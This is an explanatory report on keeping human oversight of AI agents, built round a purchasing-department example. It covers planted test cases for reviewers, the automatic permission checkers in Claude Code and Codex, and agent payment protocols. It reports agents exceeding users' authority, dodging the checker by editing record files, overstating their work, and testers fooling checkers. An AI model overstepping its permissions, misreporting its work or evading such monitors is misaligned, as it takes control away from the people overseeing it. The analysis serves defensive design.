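3. **Mix them into ordinary work.** A planted request should look like any other and come at random times, including late in a long session. If the cases always come first thing on Monday, the department will measure its reviewers at their best.
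4. **Record what the reviewer does.** A refusal counts as a catch, and so does holding the payment to ask the warehouse. The harness also notes how many requests came before it, which evidence the reviewer opened and how long they spent on it. It should measure the time the request was open on the screen. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* took longer and longer to respond, from a median of 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests were waiting in a queue.
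5. **Measure wrongful refusals too.** The department can check which refused invoices later proved genuine. It can also plant unusual but legitimate requests, such as an order for a new type of part. Otherwise, an employee who refuses everything will get a perfect score.
6. **Reveal the test straight after the decision.** This lets the reviewer learn from a miss, and stops them from telephoning a supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist.

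Suppose the department plants 30 false invoices and its reviewers catch 24. The catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be well above or below that. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

p is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of cases (30), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is centered on 76.6% with a margin of 13.9 points on either side, so it runs from about 63% to 90%. If reviewers catch 96 of 120 cases, the rate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to between 72% and 86%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases.

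Thirty cases can be enough for some decisions. In the example of the £5,000 invoice, reviewing was worthwhile if the employee caught more than 20% of false invoices and never refused a genuine one. If they refused 5% of genuine ones, at a cost of £40 each, they had to catch more than about 40% of false ones. The whole interval lies above both figures, so the department can keep the reviews without testing further. If each wrongful refusal cost £200 instead, even catching every false invoice wouldn't justify the reviews, and the department would do better to study its wrongful refusals.

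Thirty cases are too few to show whether reviewers get tired. Even if they caught 14 of 15 cases early in a session and 10 of 15 late, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. If all 30 went to two employees, the result is much better evidence about those two than about the rest of the department.

### When planted cases outnumber real ones

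Planting test cases makes harmful requests more common, which changes the behavior being measured. If the employee handles 40 invoices a week and 0.2% are false, a real false invoice turns up about once every 12 weeks. Planting one a week makes false invoices more than 13 times as common. To collect 30 cases without exceeding the natural rate, the department would need 15,000 invoices, which would take more than seven years.

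People who see false invoices more often will probably lower their threshold for rejecting an invoice. They'll catch more false ones and may also refuse more genuine ones. A catch rate of 80% therefore measures how the employee performs in weeks with planted cases. If the department stops planting them, the rate may fall and nobody will notice.

That is a good reason to keep planting, because the extra attention can extend to real cases. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a real target in 10% of the trials. Adding planted targets helped the students detect more of the real ones without a noticeable rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that planting helped because it made targets seem more common, and not only because of the feedback. When there were two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that the researchers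 planted more often. A department that plants only changed bank accounts may therefore get no better at noticing inflated quantities.

Other research on visual search is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. A second reviewer for large payments might therefore do as much good, though this would take another person's time. Reading an invoice also differs from scanning a picture, so the department should check whether its own catch rate improves.

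Bainbridge warned against a related proposal to keep operators alert by making the automatic system fail more often on purpose, because they would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted case immediately should reduce this loss of trust, because the employee learns that the error came from the test and not from the agent.

### Remedies, and what they cost

When a test shows that reviewers miss too many harmful actions, the company can first reduce the number of prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also list ways to support reviewers, but their position paper doesn't test any of them, and there is little direct evidence from work with agents.

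| Remedy | In the purchasing department | Evidence from work with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The employee records whether the goods have arrived before seeing what the agent recommends | Li and colleagues tested an interrupting alert, which helped but left most attacks unnoticed |
| Planted errors | A missed case leads to a break or more training | Anthropic and Dissanayake and colleagues used them to measure people, not to improve them |
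| Breaks and rotation | Two employees take turns at approving payments | No direct test; the decline after 50 prompts suggests that breaks could help |
| Practice without AI | The employee matches some invoices by hand every week | No direct test; more skilled programmers caught more hidden faults |
| Separation of roles | Someone without a Friday deadline approves the payments | No direct test |

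Friction has to make people think, and a delay alone is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues note that in visual search, forcing people to pause before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. If a "Pay" button stays grey for five seconds, the employee may just look elsewhere until it becomes active. Asking which warehouse entry confirms the delivery at least directs them to the evidence.

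The case for practice rests on older work and a correlation. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught 17% of hidden faults and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. This suggests that reviewers need to know the underlying work and that using agents doesn't teach it. However, the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

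Feedback may also help. After three tasks, the same programmers saw which of their solutions had failed, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. But everyone received the feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain the improvement equally well.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company could collect review times to decide when people need a break, then use the same data to decide whom to dismiss. It could limit this risk by reporting results only for the whole department, but then it wouldn't know who needs training. Airports have chosen to track individuals. If a company does the same, it should decide beforehand who sees the results and how they may be used, or employees will have good reason to resist the tests.

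Measurement can also distort the work, because people judged by a number start working towards it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer judged by catch rate can refuse anything slightly odd, a problem that counting wrongful refusals addresses. A reviewer judged by review time can leave the prompt open while doing something else. This is harder to prevent, so review time is better used as a warning sign than as a target.

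Users may also dislike being slowed down. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to prefer systems that do less to discourage overreliance. But when Li and colleagues tested an interrupting alert, participants who missed the attack despite the alert rated that version's pleasantness at 4.59 on average, higher than with either of the other warnings. Those who noticed the attack rated it at only 3.96. A company that chooses its warnings by user satisfaction may therefore pick one that reassures people without protecting them.

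## Letting a model check routine actions

People who click through hundreds of harmless prompts tend to miss the rare harmful one, so some companies now let an automatic checker make the routine decisions. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and on 14 August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

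### Fixed rules first, then the checker

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed sequence of steps. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies determines the outcome.

1. **The user's or company's own rules.** A rule can allow a kind of action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any rule so broad that it would let the agent run whatever code it liked.
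2. **Built-in exemptions.** The agent can read files and edit those in the project's own folder without a check, apart from some protected files.
3. **The checker.** It decides on everything else, including most shell commands and web requests. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user.

A purchasing department that requires a prompt before each payment would still get one, because its rule takes effect before the checker does.

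The checker blocks some categories of action whatever the user says. By default, these cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Other dangerous actions can go ahead if the user has named them exactly. Anthropic's example is a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user can authorise one by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo".

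Even an absolute refusal works only if the checker recognises what it is dealing with, whereas a rule in the first step doesn't need that recognition. A limit the user only mentions in conversation is weaker still, because although the checker normally enforces it, it can lose the limit when the software condenses a long conversation. An instruction like Summer Yue's "confirm before acting" therefore belongs in a rule.

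Claude Code returns to manual approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If the checker missed 17% of harmful actions and each attempt were independent, an agent would get at least one harmful action through 43% of the time in three attempts and 84% of the time in ten. The real figures are probably lower, because attempts at the same thing resemble each other. When nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent carry on, so a company that runs an agent overnight needs its own rule for stopping it.

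### Inside the checker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the checker's two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. It wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter stopped, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some actions the filter had rightly stopped. On a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

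The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the checker into an approval and keeps hostile text on web pages from reaching it. Separate software scans tool results for such text and warns the agent. But the checker also lacks relevant facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. It also couldn't tell whether a warehouse had confirmed a delivery of valves unless the company's software passed that fact along, which Claude Code allows.

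OpenAI offers a similar option in Codex, called Auto-review, but its checker reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Codex can act inside the sandbox without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval, but went to the checker instead, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

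The table compares the two products, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation for Codex.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the checker | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the checker receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
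| After repeated refusals | Manual approval, after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends, after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | The user can approve the action for another attempt | The user can approve one retry, which the checker may still refuse |

In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans. These apps do more than write code. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a browser extension that clicks links and fills in forms using the user's existing logins, much as the simpler form of the purchasing agent does. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the safety figures it published in August are specifically for Claude Code, so they don't show how well a checker can judge an email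 to a supplier.

### Fewer harmful sessions, but not a fair comparison

Besides running the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade any harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

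Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, so something other than the checker may explain the gap. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow this advice, the work most likely to damage a live database will be in manual-approval sessions, which will look worse even if the checker has no effect.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose that 24 sessions in each mode did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 sessions in auto mode but only 381 with manual approval, perhaps because it was more sensitive to one kind of session, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3% with no difference in harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded in either mode. The gap persisted at every level of severity, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't correct for either bias. Anthropic could settle the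 question by randomly assigning a starting mode to some new users who have no preference.

### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, roughly nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

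An independent test a few weeks later produced a much higher figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 vague requests to do maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. For each request, they had determined exactly what the user was entitled to change. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 went beyond the user's authority.

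| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues, all changes | Ji and colleagues, changes the checker received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions missed | About 9 of 52 (17%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Legitimate actions blocked | About 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Part of the difference comes from actions the checker never received. When the agent lacked the usual command for deleting a file or cancelling a job, it often edited the file that recorded them instead. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder from checking, on the grounds that programmers can review and reverse them. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. A purchasing agent would have the same gap if its approved supplier list were an ordinary file in its own folder.

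Most of the remaining difference between the two miss rates comes from the requests. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as a user's own job and a colleague's with nearly the same name. A checker that doesn't receive tool results has little chance of telling such targets apart. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs shouldn't be used to estimate misses in ordinary use.

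In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Ji and colleagues similarly found that the checker was more likely to miss a precise action against one wrong target than a sweeping one against many, though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. For the purchasing agent, the checker might stop an order for 500,000 valves but let through an order for 500 from the wrong Hartmann.

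The test used one model, ran each request once and relied on another model to judge the results. A person agreed with 44 of 50 of those judgements. Anthropic has since changed the checker. The measured practical benefit was small, as the agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

A checker can prevent much more harm when it has better information about a command's effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, note that the same command can delete temporary files in one folder and a program's source code in another. Their system runs each command in a closed container without network access, gives the checker a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the checker rejects the command. They compared it with auto mode's checker inside Claude Code, using other companies' models for both the agent and the checker.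 In 102 tasks where a command did hidden damage, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Their method can't test a payment or an email, because nobody can undo either once it is sent. The lesson still applies, because a checker can judge a payment against the invoice and the warehouse's delivery entry, but can only guess from the amount and account number alone.

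### What the user can still see

In auto mode, the user no longer sees each action before it happens. They see only blocked actions, the agent's questions, the finished work and the log.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent blocks. The notification usually names only the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the user has to open the list to see the command. If the checker can't reach a decision, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves it off the list. The agent can still ask questions, although auto mode encourages it to keep working rather than stop for clarification. The log contains each step, but the screen may collapse the steps into a line such as "Ran 3 shell commands" until the user expands it.

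The notifications cover only the actions that the checker blocked, so a harmful action it missed looks like any other completed step. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block. In the other 90% or so, users received no notifications from the checker, even if it had missed harmful actions.

### Alerts and a daily summary for the purchasing agent

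The purchasing department could keep its rules for payments and bank details, and let a checker review the agent's emails to suppliers. Until now, an employee has had to approve each one. The department first needs to know how often the checker would be wrong, because this determines whether anyone will read its alerts.

Suppose the checker handles 2,000 actions a week, two of them harmful. At Anthropic's rates, it would block eight harmless actions and one or two harmful ones, few enough for an employee to review easily. At the rates Ji and colleagues found, it would block about 400 harmless actions a week and one harmful action every two or three weeks. The employee would soon ignore the alerts, and approval fatigue would return.

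The department can measure these rates with planted cases, as it does for its reviewers. A checker is much easier to test than a person because it can process thousands of old emails in a night, and it doesn't catch a larger share of harmful cases when they are common. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker's block rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the department should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the rules.

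Alerts should interrupt the employee only when there is something to do:

| Event | What the employee receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| The checker blocks a message that contains bank details | The message and the agent's next action | At once |
| The checker blocks three actions in a row, or stops working | A notice that the agent has paused, with the actions it tried | At once |
| The agent needs an answer before it can order | The question and its deadline | At once if the deadline is today, otherwise with the other questions |
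| The checker blocks anything else | One line with a link | In the daily summary |
| The checker allows an email or order | One line with a link | In the daily summary |
| The agent reads a file or drafts an order | Nothing, but the log records it | On request |

The fifth row matters most, because it is the employee's only chance to notice what the checker missed. A summary might look like this:

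> **Purchasing agent, Thursday**
>
> **Waiting for you:** 3 payments (€12,400) and 1 question about a delivery date. *Open*
>
> **Sent in the company's name:** 11 emails and 5 reorders (€1,640). You can still cancel 4 of the reorders before 18:00. *Open list*
>
> **Blocked:** 1 email to Brandt Seals that included Hartmann Valves' prices. The agent then sent it without the prices. *Compare the two*
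>
> **Not checked:** 2 emails, because the checker gave no answer. Neither went out. *Open*
>
> **Please read this one:** an email to Lindner Gaskets, chosen at random. *Open*

The harness should compile this summary from its own log, since agents often overstate what they have done. The summary can be short. In Wu and colleagues' system, reports of a command's effects had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full technical record.

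The "Blocked" line includes what the agent did next because a refusal often leads to a second attempt. Here the second email was harmless, but an agent might reword the prices instead of removing them. The random email gives the department a small, steady sample of allowed actions. If the employee reads one each working day for a year, about 250 emails, and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad emails is probably below about 1.2%. A sample this small can't rule out rare disasters, but it is enough to reveal a checker that regularly lets bad emails through.

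### Whether a checker should replace the prompts

The case for replacing approval prompts is that they waste people's limited attention. A checker can read the four-hundredth command as carefully as the first, leaving people free to write the rules and examine the agent's plans. Without a checker, people often don't review commands carefully anyway. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", presumably to avoid being asked. Anthropic calls its checker a substantial improvement for people who skip all checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

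This is convincing for the prompts. The promised benefit for plans is less certain, because none of the published results show that people read plans more carefully once the prompts are gone. Approving a plan also has greater consequences in Claude Code, because the first option on the approval screen both accepts the plan and starts auto mode. One click can therefore decide what the agent will do and whether a person or a model will check its actions.

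Simon Willison, a software developer who has predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he worries more about instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test such attacks, and reports that none of 720 attempts (72 scenarios, each run ten times) succeeded against its newest models in auto mode.

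The product did very well in that test, but the result is weak evidence that the checker helps, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attempt without it. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with all permission checks off. The attackers had also tuned their attempts against an older model. The Codex results from the same test give a better idea of what a checker can add. There, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review.

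Willison wants more independent confirmation, which is hard to get. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, notes that Anthropic hasn't released its checker's source code, so the study could test the checker only inside Claude Code and only on calls that the agent chose to make. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code, but Ji and colleagues tested a version from April, and Wu and colleagues ran the checker on another company's model. Neither result describes the current checker as most customers use it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's checker into approving commands. A company should assume that a determined attacker can deceive any checker of this kind.

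Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An agent that has to email suppliers still needs a checker, but restricting its access can limit the damage when the checker misses something. The purchasing department could give the agent one supplier's records at a time and let it write only to that supplier's known addresses. An email that got past the checker could still commit the company to an order, but it couldn't reveal one supplier's prices to another.

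## Keeping sight of agents when businesses connect their systems directly

A purchasing department can restrict which addresses its agent writes to, but it can't control what a supplier's system does with a message. When the two systems connect directly, the supplier's part of the transaction runs on a computer the department can't inspect, and there may be nobody watching the department's own part.

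### Tools on a page and tools on a server

An agent that works in a browser usually has to navigate pages built for people and guess which button adds an item to the basket. *WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a proposed browser standard from Microsoft and Google, would instead let a page register JavaScript functions as tools for the agent, each with a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. A supplier's page might offer one function that searches the catalogue and another that fills the basket. When the agent calls a function, the page's own code runs it, and the page can change in front of the user.

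The proposal lists human-in-the-loop work as a goal, with users keeping "visibility and control" over the page. It is not intended for fully autonomous agents, for which it suggests A2A, or for work that no person is present to observe.

*When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) compares a WebMCP tool to an expert in a shop and an ordinary MCP server to a call centre. The WebMCP tool exists only while its web page is open, and it uses the login of the person who opened the page. An MCP server's tool is available whenever the server is running, even with no page open, and it uses the server's own credentials. Someone can still sit at a chat window while an agent calls a server, but they see only what the agent's software displays.

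In one of Walderman and colleagues' examples, a user called Jen designs a flyer with an agent's help. The agent's edits appear as a batch of uncommitted changes, which Jen can easily reverse. When the agent calls a tool for ordering prints, the site only opens its checkout page, where Jen reviews the order and clicks the button.

However, the site's developers chose to have the tool stop at the checkout page, and they could have written it to place the order at once. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, tells developers that they can add a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases. Its security guidance notes that how to manage consent across the parties involved is still under discussion. WebMCP makes an agent's work easier to see, but a user who is reading another tab may still miss a purchase.

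The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is also a draft, and it is not on the standards track of W3C, the web's main standards body. Since version 149, Chrome has let websites test the feature through an origin trial. Minutes from W3C (2026) show that in May the group was planning an early review by W3C's privacy and security specialists, among others.

### One order by both routes

Suppose the department needs 12 valves. Hartmann Valves sells a stainless steel model for €40 and a brass one for €34, and the department has bought both before. The new valves are for pumps that handle salt water, which can corrode brass, but nobody has recorded this. The agent may reorder usual parts for up to €500 without asking.

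| Step | Through Hartmann's page | Through Hartmann's server |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At 10:00 the employee logs in to Hartmann's shop and asks the agent for 12 valves | At 02:00 the planning software reports low stock, and the agent calls the server with the company's credentials |
| Search | The page displays both models | The server returns both models as data |
| Choice | The agent puts the brass valves in the basket; the employee notices and swaps them | The agent chooses the brass valves |
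| Order | The checkout page shows €480, and the employee confirms | The server accepts an order for €408 and returns an order number |
| Afterwards | The employee knows what is coming | The employee reads "12 valves, Hartmann, €408" in the morning |

The agent broke no rule on the server route. The supplier, quantity and price were all fine. The employee caught the mistake on the page because it happened to show a detail that nobody had thought to put in a rule. The company can build a prompt for the server route, but whoever designs it has to guess which details will matter.

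The record is also split between the two companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent can generally see everything it produces, while a service provider sees only what concerns its own service. The department's trace might show that Hartmann's sales agent recommended brass, but only Hartmann's trace could show that it did so because the warehouse had too many brass valves.

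The same gap can hide harm that an agent does to others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that a company whose agent passes infectious code or prompts to another agent would not observe the effects.

Permission becomes harder to trace when agents pass work on. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for delivery "as soon as possible". Hartmann's sales agent takes this as a request for express freight and books it with a haulier's agent for €350. The haulier has a valid booking and Hartmann has the purchasing agent's message, but the department's employee never agreed to express freight. All three companies' logs may be accurate, yet none records a person approving the €350. A court might settle who pays, but the employee had no chance to object before the booking was made.

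Agents can also create sub-agents to do part of a task. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked methods for determining when an agent had done so. An ordinary access token works for only one service, so it can't be used to link an agent's activity there to its activity elsewhere or to the activity of its sub-agents. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described risk management for multi-agent systems and agentic supply chains as an area of ongoing research.

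### What electronic data interchange left to people

Businesses exchanged orders without a page or a person involved long before they had AI agents. In electronic data interchange (EDI), which dates from the second half of the twentieth century, a buyer's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer as a coded message. Delivery notices and invoices come back the same way, and usually nobody reads them.

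Before the first real order, people at the two companies typically agree which messages they will exchange, what each code means and when an order counts as accepted. They also load part numbers and prices into both systems and send test messages. Once the connection is running, software can compare each invoice with the order and the delivery, and send any mismatch to a clerk.

The program that sends the orders has very little freedom. It can send a wrong quantity, but it can't substitute brass for the specified material, ask for delivery "as soon as possible" or change the price. An agent can do all of these things, so testing the connection before launch reveals much less about how the agent will behave later.

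A company can keep much of EDI's protection by letting its agent choose only among agreed part numbers and prices and having ordinary software write the final order. The agent would use free text only for questions, and a reply that changed the terms would go to an employee. This makes the agent less useful for finding new suppliers, but departments rarely need one for routine reorders, such as replacing a valve.

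### Permission signed in advance

When an agent buys from a company that has no standing agreement with its owner, it needs another way to prove what it may do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed by Google, uses mandates, signed records of what a person has authorised and within what limits. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* reported that Google had contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys. The current version, 0.2, added support for payments made while the person is absent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that this is still a pre-release version number.

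AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates what an agent may buy from what it may pay. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (which supplies the means of payment), the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be closed, covering one finished basket at one price, or open, setting limits within which the agent can put a basket together.

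With the employee present, the purchase from Hartmann would go like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and Hartmann's system signs it, which fixes the goods and the price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the employee the basket and the payment. This is a screen that runs ordinary code, and the protocol does not allow a language model to operate it.
3. The employee confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates. They are tied to Hartmann's signed basket by a digest, so nobody can use them for a different one.
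4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Hartmann. Hartmann's system compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. Signed receipts then go back to the agent, and the credential provider gets one for the payment.

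The trusted surface protects the employee from an agent that misdescribes its work, because the employee sees the purchase itself and doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

AP2's *Flow Examples* also describes what happens when the employee is absent. Before leaving, the employee signs open mandates that contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. Later the agent fills a basket, signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment against the employee's payment limits, and Hartmann checks the basket against the limits on goods. Ordinary code has to make these checks, even if a language model runs the rest of Hartmann's sales system.

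According to a guide from Eco, the limits can cover the sellers, goods, budget, means of payment, dates and how often the agent may buy. How well they work depends on their wording. A mandate for "12 valves from Hartmann, up to €500" permits the brass ones unless it includes the steel model's part number. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the employee wants before they sign. That may expose a misunderstanding, but people also tend to approve sensible-sounding plans that don't mention the problem.

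Hartmann can also bring the employee back if its system can't determine whether a basket meets the limits. The system can return an error and require the employee to approve the finished basket. The credential provider can do the same. This is a useful safeguard, but a seller has mixed motives for using it, because asking the employee may lose the sale, while a wrong delivery may lead to a refund.

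Open mandates are weakest when several purchases share one budget. An agent with a €500 mandate could present it to two suppliers at the same time, and each would see an order within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that relies on the agent to comply is weak protection. The credential provider is better placed to stop the second payment, if both payments go through it.

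A shared record of what remains in the budget would deal with this more generally. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, described such records in a 2026 draft under the name "Intent Services". Companies involved in a payment could register what a consumer had authorised, look it up and update it as purchases add up. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo collected comments until 30 September 2026, and the draft is only a basis for possible specifications.

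AP2 would not have settled the dispute about express freight either. Its current version does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, and a mandate does not prove that goods have arrived.

Even a sound protocol can fail if the software that implements it is flawed. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in three platforms that let agents make purchases. The attacks exploited weak checks in the payment process and worked regardless of which model ran the agent, so a company should have someone test the payment connection itself.

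### What each substitute lets a person know

Mandates replace one part of what a user at a screen can do. Companies can combine them with several other controls, which give people different information at different times.

| Substitute | What a person can know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Closed mandate, person present | The exact goods, seller and price | Before the purchase |
| Open mandate, person absent | The limits; later, the exact purchase | Limits before, purchase from the receipt |
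| Spending limit | The most that the agent can spend | Before |
| Approved counterparties | Who can receive orders or money | Before |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and possibly for whom | During or after |
| Shared log | What each company's system did | Usually after, when someone compares the records |
| Alert | That an agent has crossed a set line | During, if someone is there to read it |
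| Revocation | That a permission has ended | Once every company that accepts it has confirmed |

**Spending limits** work best where the agent can't change them, at the bank or with the payment credential. AAIF reports that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built a way to give an agent a restricted credential instead of a real card number. Each works only on its own company's network, and nobody has published an open standard that covers them all. A department that sets a €5,000 limit on each of two networks therefore risks €10,000, unless its own software also keeps a combined total.

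**Approved counterparties** bring back some of the certainty of EDI. In the first version of AP2, trust would depend in the short term on lists of approved agents that each company curated by hand. Such a list can keep an agent from paying a stranger, but it doesn't show whom an approved supplier's agent will involve in turn, such as a haulier that might be on nobody's list.

**Agent identifiers** are attached to what an agent sends so that the recipient can tell an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest adding an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people or companies behind it. Their 2025 paper treats the link to a person or company separately and calls it identity binding. This link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only for good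 reason, much as an internet provider may identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

Industry has since built parts of this. According to AAIF, Cloudflare led the draft of Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their web requests so that websites can verify who sent them. Cloudflare and Visa then created the Trusted Agent Protocol, which also shows whether an agent is browsing or trying to pay. Help Net Security reports that a FIDO working group is developing ways to tell a user's own actions from an agent's. EMVCo may later add a signal that marks card payments made by agents.

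*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful agent without registering every agent. It uses a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent picks up and its vendor can then search for. Canaries made of particular words were almost always detectable when nobody tried to hide them. Canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and an agent that filtered them out did worse at its task. Because the method depends on a vendor, it offers little help with an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer.

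A supplier that knows who sent an order still doesn't know whether anyone wanted it. An agent's identifier could include a claim that a person reviews its actions, but the supplier would have trouble checking how well that person reviews them. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite the precedent of TRUSTe, which certified websites for privacy but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Certificates for agents could mislead in the same way unless someone audits the certifiers.

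Shared logs help most when both companies can recognise the same event. Signed receipts make this possible for an AP2 purchase because each refers to the mandate it responds to. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a companion standard that links a person's identity, their instructions and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record for buyers, sellers and card issuers. The article says business procurement is among the standard's intended uses.

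These records cover what someone authorised and what the agent bought. They are less likely to show why Hartmann's agent recommended brass, since that depends on the conversation between the agents and on Hartmann's internal data. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how others can obtain it. The department should settle this with its suppliers in advance. For example, both sides could agree to log every message under the order number, keep the log for two years and hand over the relevant part in a dispute, without giving each other access to their whole systems.

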